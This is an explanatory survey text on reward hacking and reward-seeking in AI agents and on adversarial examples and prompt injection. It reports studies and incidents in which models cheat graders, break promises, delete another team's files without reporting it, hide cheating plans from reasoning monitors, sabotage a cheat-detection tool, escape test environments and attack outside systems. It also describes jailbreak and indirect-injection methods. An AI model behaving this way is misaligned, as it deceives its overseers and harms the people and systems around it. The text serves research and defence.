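An agent may stumble on a trick that works, or it may work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as having some idea of one's grader and acting on what one believes it rewards. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may habitually skip difficult tests without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave impeccably as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

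That second possibility makes reward-seeking hard to detect, because an honest model and a reward-seeker act alike whenever the grader rewards honesty. The two differ only if the grader and the developer want different things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts with invented documents. They trained one copy of a model on articles and papers written as though graders rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy read the reverse. If $f$ is some feature of the model's behaviour, the measure is

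$$\text{grader gap} = \operatorname{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{rate}_f(\text{developer wants } f),$$

where the other party wants the opposite of $f$ in each case. A model that ignores both has a gap near zero, and a model that follows its developer has a negative one.

The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completion and 24% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points. In another case, a late version returned 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and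 stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

These results concern unfinished versions of a 2025 model, and the trend was stronger on some tests than on others. They are still troubling because the late version's honesty depended on what it thought would earn a reward. A developer who tested it while it believed that graders value honesty would have seen it keep its word nearly every time.

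#### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for other models, with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, the operator asks an agent to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

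Each model attempted each scenario five times, and 0.8% is about one run in 125. The uncertainty is large. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best models therefore means little, but the gap between them and the worst is far too wide to be chance. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so outsiders can check the ranking.

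A low rate on these tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat at least sometimes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. A configuration error made one test impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems.

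AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating in AI models, and Rogero lists studies that point in opposite directions. How a developer trains a model probably matters more. Greater capability does change the kind of cheating. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to find a way to pass a cybersecurity test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board. Earlier that month, OpenAI had discovered that its models had gained control of an internal software system. Rogero reports that the company revoked their access, fixed the weaknesses and continued the training.

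Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did so. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had seen such a cheat and 32% among those who had seen none.

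All these figures depend on somebody recognising a cheat. Asking the model is unreliable, because in AISI's tests models described their own attempts as wrong less than half the time. The institute therefore used another model to read the records, and regards its counts as a lower limit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks in advance, so a program can detect whether an agent has used one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others that nobody planted.

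### Remedies and their limits

#### Learning the reward from people

If designers can't write down what they want, they may still recognise it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula, from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. The standard method assumes that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

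$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}},$$

and adjusts the reward model $r$ until these probabilities match the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a large difference means near-certain preference and equal scores mean a coin toss.

Training a reward model on human choices replaces a hand-written proxy with a learned one. The people choosing may be wrong, as in an experiment where a simulated claw hovered between the camera and a ball and appeared to have grasped it. The reward model may also learn the wrong thing from correct choices. Optimisation finds both kinds of error, much as an attacker finds an adversarial example. Rogero recounts that OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and that it scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned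 these creatures more, their outputs were used to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

Correcting one error can make another worse. Reward models often give long answers higher scores, so a developer may subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied such a penalty while training a small Llama model. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Length and confidence both raise the reward model's score, and when the penalty offset the gain from length, training increased confidence instead.

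Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that this test can't show whether the correction worked. Success, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. This is because the trained model will write different answers, which the set contains no information about. The remedy is to train a model on the corrected reward, then check its own outputs for several biases at once. None of the 30 corrections they surveyed was published with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

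#### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A model could also take its stated reward as a clue to what the designers want instead of as the final word. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their example is a robot whose designer had only grass and paths in mind when choosing the reward, and which then comes across lava. A literal robot would cross the lava if that were shorter, because the reward doesn't mention it. The proposed robot reasons by Bayes' rule,

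$$\Pr(V \mid P) \propto \Pr(\text{designer writes } P \mid V)\,\Pr(V).$$

A designer writing a reward for a world without lava would write the same one whether they hated lava or didn't mind it. A robot that later encounters lava therefore can't tell from the reward whether to avoid it, and a cautious robot goes around it.

The method needs a good model of how designers make mistakes and a range of possible intentions that includes the right one. A robot that considers too many intentions may avoid everything new. Calculating the probabilities is feasible in a small grid world, but nobody knows how to do it exactly for everything a person might want from a chatbot. Developers use a looser form of the idea when they train an assistant to ask about an ambiguous request.

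#### Limiting drift from the starting model

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues write the objective as

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[P(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $P(x,y)$ is the proxy's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{P(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

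Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an honest answer and a flattering one, and the reward model wrongly gives the flattering one an extra point. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained model prefers flattery by 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, the ratio is $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. A strong penalty limits the effect of a scoring error, but it equally limits the effect of a point that an answer deserves, because it applies to any change from the starting model, whether improvement or exploitation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that in their reinforcement learning experiments the penalty brought no measurable advantage over stopping training earlier. The penalty is also a poor guide to harm, since a model can stay close to its starting point on average and still do something terrible in one rare situation.

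#### Repairing the grader

Developers can try to close loopholes in tests by hiding the tests from the agent, keeping the answers off its machine and blocking access to sites that contain the answers. Rogero reports that sources generally agree this reduces cheating. However, he also describes how agents trained by Alibaba's Qwen team looked for other commands after the team blocked some routes to GitHub, a site that hosts code.

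Rejecting cheats after they happen is a weaker measure. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. In training, a grader that catches most cheats still rewards the ones it misses, which are likely to be better hidden. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehaviour, but warned that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

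A grader can also read the model's written reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep its plans out of the written reasoning while it went on cheating. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against strong training pressure on written reasoning, so that it remains useful as evidence. Even without a penalty, that evidence is incomplete. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

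#### Written principles

Developers can also state what they want in ordinary language. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, then compares pairs of answers using the same list to provide a reward. A principle such as "do not flatter the user" covers cases that no list of tests would. But training still needs a numerical reward, which depends on how a model interprets the principle, and the principle has no effect unless the reward reflects it. OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models when it released the April 2025 update.

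*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found that the way a developer teaches a model principles matters. Training older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

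This is encouraging because the good behaviour carried over even though the advice looked quite different from the situations in the test. Good behaviour doesn't always carry over. According to Rogero, when Anthropic used RLHF on a model that had learned deceptive habits from reward hacking, the training removed those habits in casual chats but not in more complex tasks.

#### Inoculation prompting

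An unusual remedy for one side effect of reward hacking is to give the model permission to cheat. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive in general. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Apparently, rewarding the model for cheating had also taught it to ignore what people want.

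Inoculation prompting changes that lesson by telling the model in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, so a model that cheats is following instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated in the training tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises other experiments in which a model was trained on examples of cheating, with prompts that asked for it, and did not pick up the habit.

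Inoculation limits the damage from a faulty grader but doesn't fix the grader, so training still rewards the model for solving some tasks badly. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and have already found gaps in it. Misbehaviour may persist undetected and return when a later prompt resembles the training prompt.

### Can better specification solve the problem?

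Some engineers regard these failures as a long list of bugs. In their view, the boat circled because its reward was carelessly chosen, and a reward for finishing first would have stopped it. Thumbs-up clicks were likewise a poor measure of usefulness, and spending was a poor measure of medical need in the health algorithm mentioned earlier. Gray Swan's results partly support this view. The best current agents cheated on 0.8% of runs and the worst on 62.8%, so developers' choices evidently make a large difference. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of that difference comes from better rewards and how much from other training.

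The opposing view is that any fixed proxy fails under enough optimisation. This is often summed up as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy can fail this way. But as the cleaning robot example showed, a proxy that can fail won't necessarily fail seriously, so the general claim also needs a premise about the proxy's errors.

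Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyzed one such premise in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an independent error. If enormous errors are vanishingly rare, weakening the penalty on drift can increase the model's true value without limit. If they are merely uncommon (a heavy-tailed distribution), the easiest way to get a very high score is to find one of them, and the model can end up with a huge score and no gain in true value. The reward models they examined seemed to have the safer kind of error distribution. This is only partly reassuring, because the errors are hardly independent of the answers' other features, as the preference for length shows.

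The claim that any fixed proxy fails is therefore too strong as a law, but it is a good warning to developers, who seldom know what errors their proxy makes on outputs unlike any that models have produced so far. Developers also don't have to keep the proxy fixed. They can collect new human judgements on the current model's answers, stop optimising before the peak, and change the grader when they find a fault. The difficulty is finding the fault. GPT-4o's flattery came to light within days because millions of people could see it, whereas a well-hidden cheat in a long piece of code may go unnoticed for years.

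Better specification seems to work best where a check covers nearly everything people want. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, so a person only has to make sure that it proves the right statement. Few other tasks can be checked so completely. For advice, research or management, a grader has to judge quality, and a model can learn to get good grades without doing good work.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about the reward, over habits that earn a high reward without it. The hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As a simplified example, suppose a run consists of 10,000 updates. If all of them come from one coding task, every update can reinforce a trick that works only on that task. If they are spread evenly over 100 tasks, only 100 updates can reinforce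 each such trick, while all 10,000 can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader will reward. That habit can therefore start out much rarer and still become dominant. In the toy model, enough variety made up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking.

More varied training is the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation, and it would have taught the agent to look for the coin rather than run right. If the hypothesis is correct, however, it can also teach a capable model to look for the grader. The growing grader gap in o3 is consistent with this but doesn't test it, since Højmark and colleagues followed a single run and did not vary the mix of tasks. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same computing power, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, then compare their grader gaps.

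## Adversarial examples: inputs built to cause errors

Attackers look for a model's mistakes on purpose, whereas training can exploit a reward model's mistakes without anyone intending it. The model under attack is usually finished and was trained on a sensible objective. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary image classifier that labelled 94.1% of test photographs correctly. When they changed each photograph by at most 3% of the brightness range, choosing the changes to cause errors, accuracy fell to 0.7%.

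### Goals, knowledge and permitted changes

Nobody can defend a model against every conceivable attack. An attacker who can rewrite the weights, or swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, can always change the model's answer. A claim that a model is robust therefore needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

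An attacker may want to cause any error or a specific one. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector flags a harmless program. Attackers' access to the model ranges from white-box, where they have the model's weights and can calculate how each part of an input affects the output, to black-box, where they can only submit inputs and see the results.

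The attacker's capabilities determine the perturbation set, which contains every changed version of one input that the attacker may use. In research on images, it usually contains all versions in which no colour value differs from the original by more than a small number $\varepsilon$:

$$S(x) = \{\, x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

An adversarial example is any $x'$ in $S(x)$ that the model misclassifies. Researchers keep $\varepsilon$ small because a small change doesn't alter what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same.

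Real attackers don't have to keep their changes tiny. The author of a malicious program can alter it freely as long as it still does its damage, and someone uploading a pirated film can rotate or distort the picture. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, therefore advise researchers not to focus too heavily on tiny changes. Carlini and colleagues had already conceded that this threat model is highly limited, but defended it because it is precise and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks. However, a model that resists tiny changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture.

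### Perturbation sets, hard test images and distribution shift

Each input has its own perturbation set, which is enormous. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If an attacker may move each value up or down by up to two steps out of 255, each has five possible settings, and the number of permitted images has more than 105,000 digits. No test can try them all, so attackers and testers have to search for the ones that cause errors.

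An adversarial example set is a collection of existing adversarial examples, made from many different inputs, that people use to test or train models. It may contain a few thousand files, which anyone can download to measure a model's accuracy. A good score proves less than it seems to, because the examples were found to fool an earlier model, and an attacker can search for new changes to the original inputs that fool the current one.

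A collection of adversarial examples can also consist of unaltered pictures. To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of animals and objects, discarded those that the widely used model ResNet-50 could label correctly, and selected clear images from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after this filtering and 80 ended up in the collection. Another model, DenseNet-121, labelled about 2% of the 7,500 chosen images correctly, while people labelled roughly 90% correctly.

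These unaltered photographs count as adversarial examples because the researchers chose them for the errors they cause. The 2% doesn't estimate how often DenseNet-121 fails in normal use, since the collection contains only pictures that a similar model got wrong. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds caused part of the difficulty, and a system that first located the object in the picture reached 53.95% accuracy.

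Distribution shift means that the inputs a model meets in use differ from those it learned from. It has no attacker, and nobody selects the inputs for the errors they cause. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues give the example of stop signs, which may be tilted or partly hidden, or may appear on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. If $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, $Q$ the new one and $L$ the model's error on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the two problems call for different measurements:

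$$\text{shift: } \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big], \qquad \text{attack: } \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Tests of robustness to attack need to measure a model's worst-case performance around each input, whereas tests of robustness to distribution shift measure its average performance under new conditions. Random testing can miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

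Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small deliberate changes, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. Yet the problems are related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, present evidence that errors on small deliberate changes and errors on randomly noisy images come from the same underlying phenomenon. Training against tiny changes may help less with cluttered backgrounds because clutter changes the scene, whereas noise changes many values slightly, as an attacker does.

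### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only arithmetic. Take a model that multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each value by $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total is

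$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i) = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose the image has 150,528 values, the average absolute weight is 0.01, and $\varepsilon$ is 2/255. The score rises by

$$\frac{2}{255} \times 150{,}528 \times 0.01 \approx 11.8.$$

If a model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic formula, a score of −5 gives a 0.7% probability that the picture shows a cat. Adding 11.8 raises the score to 6.8 and the probability to 99.9%, although each colour value has changed by less than 1% of its range.

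Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.01, adding or subtracting 2/255 at random typically moves the score by about 0.03, while the deliberate change moves it nearly 400 times as far. A model can therefore be accurate on grainy photographs and still make errors on images altered by an attacker.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable. Deep networks aren't linear, but an attacker with white-box access can calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the error, and then shift each value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This made a small deep network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits.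 Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, which also makes them easier to train.

However, the assumption of linearity doesn't hold exactly. Many networks consist of pieces, each linear over a small region of inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the attacker's direction crosses more boundaries between regions than a random direction does. This refutes the claim that the model is linear around each input. It is weaker evidence against the idea that many small changes add up, because a function made of many pieces can still rise steadily from one to the next.

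### Useful features that people cannot see

On the linear account, an adversarial change need not carry any information about what the picture shows. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that it often does, in a form that people can't see. They call any number that can be calculated from an image a feature. If the label $y$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature $f$ is useful when it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust when this remains true after the attacker's worst permitted change:

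$$\text{useful: } \ \mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} y\,f(x')\Big] > 0.$$

Suppose a faint texture measures 0.02 in every cat photograph and −0.02 in every dog photograph. The texture predicts the label perfectly, so ordinary training encourages a model to use it. But an attacker who can shift the texture by 0.03 can make it indicate the wrong animal. The shape of the ears might predict the label slightly less well but be far harder to change.

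To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a wrong class for each picture. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to that class, then labelled it to match, so a photograph that still looked like a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new model only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. When they had picked the wrong classes at random, the model scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

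In a stricter version, every cat was labeled "deer", and every other class likewise took the next one's label. A model that learned only from what the images visibly showed would call ordinary cats deer and get nearly everything wrong. Ilyas and colleagues' model got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the tiny changes.

#### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in an experiment with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but replied that the stricter version of their experiment rules this explanation out, because the visible features in that version point to the wrong answer.

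In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for changes that would fool one model but not ten others trained on the same task. They fooled the target 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained model only 0.8% of the time. Changes made by the standard method fooled a fresh model 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with his own changes, the new model scored only 2.5% on normal photographs. His adversarial examples exploited quirks of one model and contained nothing that another model could learn from.

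He also constructed a task without any fragile features, in which a network had to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some random noise added and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. The network was robust after a single pass through the training data, but after he trained it until it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 could make it misclassify an image.

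Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had never meant to exclude such bugs, only to argue that removing them wouldn't be enough. Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure what share of attacks exploit bugs. They attacked one model and checked whether each successful change also affected four copies trained from different random starting weights. With changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the copies, which suggests that they exploited bugs. The share fell to 0.2% with changes of up to 8/255, so attackers who can make larger changes apparently rely almost entirely on features that the copies use too.

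Researchers still disagree about whether these features count as useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained models on pictures containing only the non-robust features, using the usual method, which relies on labels, and three that don't. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods kept only 31% of the accuracy it reached with normal pictures, compared with 79% for the worst result with robust features. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many of these features may respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a cat's whiskers.

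The linear and feature accounts are compatible. The first explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, and the second explains why training gives weight to the values that an attacker changes. If all adversarial examples were bugs, a better model could be both more accurate and more robust. But if many exploit features that help on ordinary images, a robust model has to do without some of those features and will probably lose accuracy.

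### From road signs to web pages

#### Physical objects

An attacker usually can't edit the images from a car's camera directly, but could put stickers on a stop sign so that the software classifies it as a speed limit sign. The stickers would have to work from many distances and angles, in sun and in rain. The perturbation set in this case is every way of altering the sign that a driver would still read as "stop", and no simple formula describes it. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposes a way to learn these sets from examples of real changes, such as different lighting.

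Altered road signs are a common example in research, but Carlini and colleagues note that attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Spammers and malware writers have an obvious financial motive. A self-driving car will probably encounter far more dirty or half-hidden signs than altered ones. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing the views from several cameras and looking for inconsistencies, which might protect a car from an altered sign in a way that isn't possible with a single photograph.

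#### Language models and agents

Attackers can't make tiny numerical changes to a sentence, but they can add, replace or disguise words. They may want the model to produce abusive text, give dangerous information or take an action that the user never wanted. For example, some short triggers make a model write racist text.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection. In a jailbreak, someone gets a model to break its safety rules, for example through role play, persuasion over several turns or a request in another language. In a prompt injection, the system treats an attacker's text as instructions. The injection is indirect if the text arrives inside a web page, an e-mail, a document or the output of another program. The user is then the victim and may never see the text,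 as with the white line in the invented applicant's CV. A human assistant who found an order to forward confidential files in a stranger's e-mail would realise that it didn't come from the boss.

Indirect injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should work on as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user, but the model still has to infer from the text what counts as an instruction. Rescorla draws the drastic conclusion that a system's behaviour can't be trusted once it reads anything from a third party.

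The damage depends on what the system can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. In 2025 a flaw named EchoLeak became public in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's documents and messages. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a specially written e-mail could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A patch has since closed the flaw, but all such assistants still mix instructions and data, which is what made it possible.

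As with toxic output, small chances add up over many attempts. If each hostile e-mail independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. So a model that resists 99% of attempts can still be unsafe for an agent that reads its user's whole inbox.

### Defences and what they cost

#### Adversarial training

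Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part searches for the version of each input that causes the largest error, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. In practice, the program changes a training image in several small steps, following the gradient towards a larger error. After each step, it brings any value that has changed too much back within the limit. It then updates the weights using the altered image and the correct label. The program has to search again as the model changes, because old attacks may no longer work. With ten search steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as normal.

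Goodfellow and colleagues had used a simpler, single-step version. On handwritten digits, it cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary digits. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two trials, as expected if random changes tend to cancel out.

On photographs, the defence has a clear cost. Crawford and colleagues compared a normal and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

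| Test images | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| Changes up to 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| Changes up to 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| Changes up to 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The robust model makes about twice as many mistakes as the standard model on unaltered photographs (12.2% against 5.9%). If all mistakes were equally bad, it would make fewer in total only when more than about 9% of the inputs were attacks with changes of up to 8/255. Few systems are attacked that often, but a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake. Adversarial training is therefore better suited to a malware detector than to a program that sorts holiday photographs.

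The figures come from one medium-sized model and one method of attack, so they aren't the best anyone has achieved. They show how much the protection depends on the perturbation set. At 8/255 the robust model still got most photographs right, but at 16/255 it got only one in seven right.

#### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search might find an attack that training missed. Randomised smoothing does give one. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change shorter than

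$$R = \frac{s}{2}\big(z(p_A) - z(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the answer. Here $s$ is the noise level (its standard deviation), $p_A$ is the probability of the most common class, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so $z(0.9) \approx 1.28$ and $z(0.1) \approx -1.28$. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is

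$$R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) \approx 0.64.$$

The guarantee holds because an attacker's change moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with the spread of the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning class can lose only a limited share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed if $p_A$ and $p_B$ are all that is known about the model.

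A radius of 0.64, spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, allows each value to change by less than half a brightness step. The attack in the linear example moved every value by two steps, so its length is about 3.0, far outside this radius. More noise would enlarge the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$.

The system can't calculate $p_A$ exactly, so it has to estimate it. It uses one batch of noisy copies to find the most common class and another to calculate a value that $p_A$ very probably exceeds, as *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes. Even if the system assigned all 100,000 copies in a batch to the same class, the certified radius at $s = 0.5$ and 99.9% confidence would be only about 1.9. The guarantee also doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the attacker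 can write a whole new paragraph.

#### Input and output classifiers

Systems built on language models often use a second model to check incoming text for hostile instructions and outgoing text for signs that an attack has worked. These checks resemble the output filters for abusive text described earlier, except that somebody is actively trying to get past them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that attackers change the formatting, alphabet, word boundaries or language of a text while keeping its meaning, so a filter that looks for particular words is easy to evade. They recommend converting text to a standard form before judging its meaning. However, a filter that judges meaning is itself a model and can have its own adversarial examples. Filters can still stop crude attacks and make the rest harder to carry out.

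#### Limits on what an agent may do

According to Rescorla, current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the usual measures, including giving the model only the permissions its task requires, running code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), labeling each text with its source, and requiring human approval for risky actions. For example, an agent that can read e-mail but cannot send anything is unable to forward the inbox, even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so.

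An agent that has only the tools it needs for its job can still leak private data. Rescorla describes a simple agent that arranges meetings with two tools, one for checking when people are free and one for sending invitations. A hostile calendar entry could contain an instruction to invite an outsider and put the user's other appointments in the description. The operator could restrict invitations to known colleagues or ask the user to approve each one. The first option makes the agent less useful, and the second works only if the user reads the invitations before approving them.

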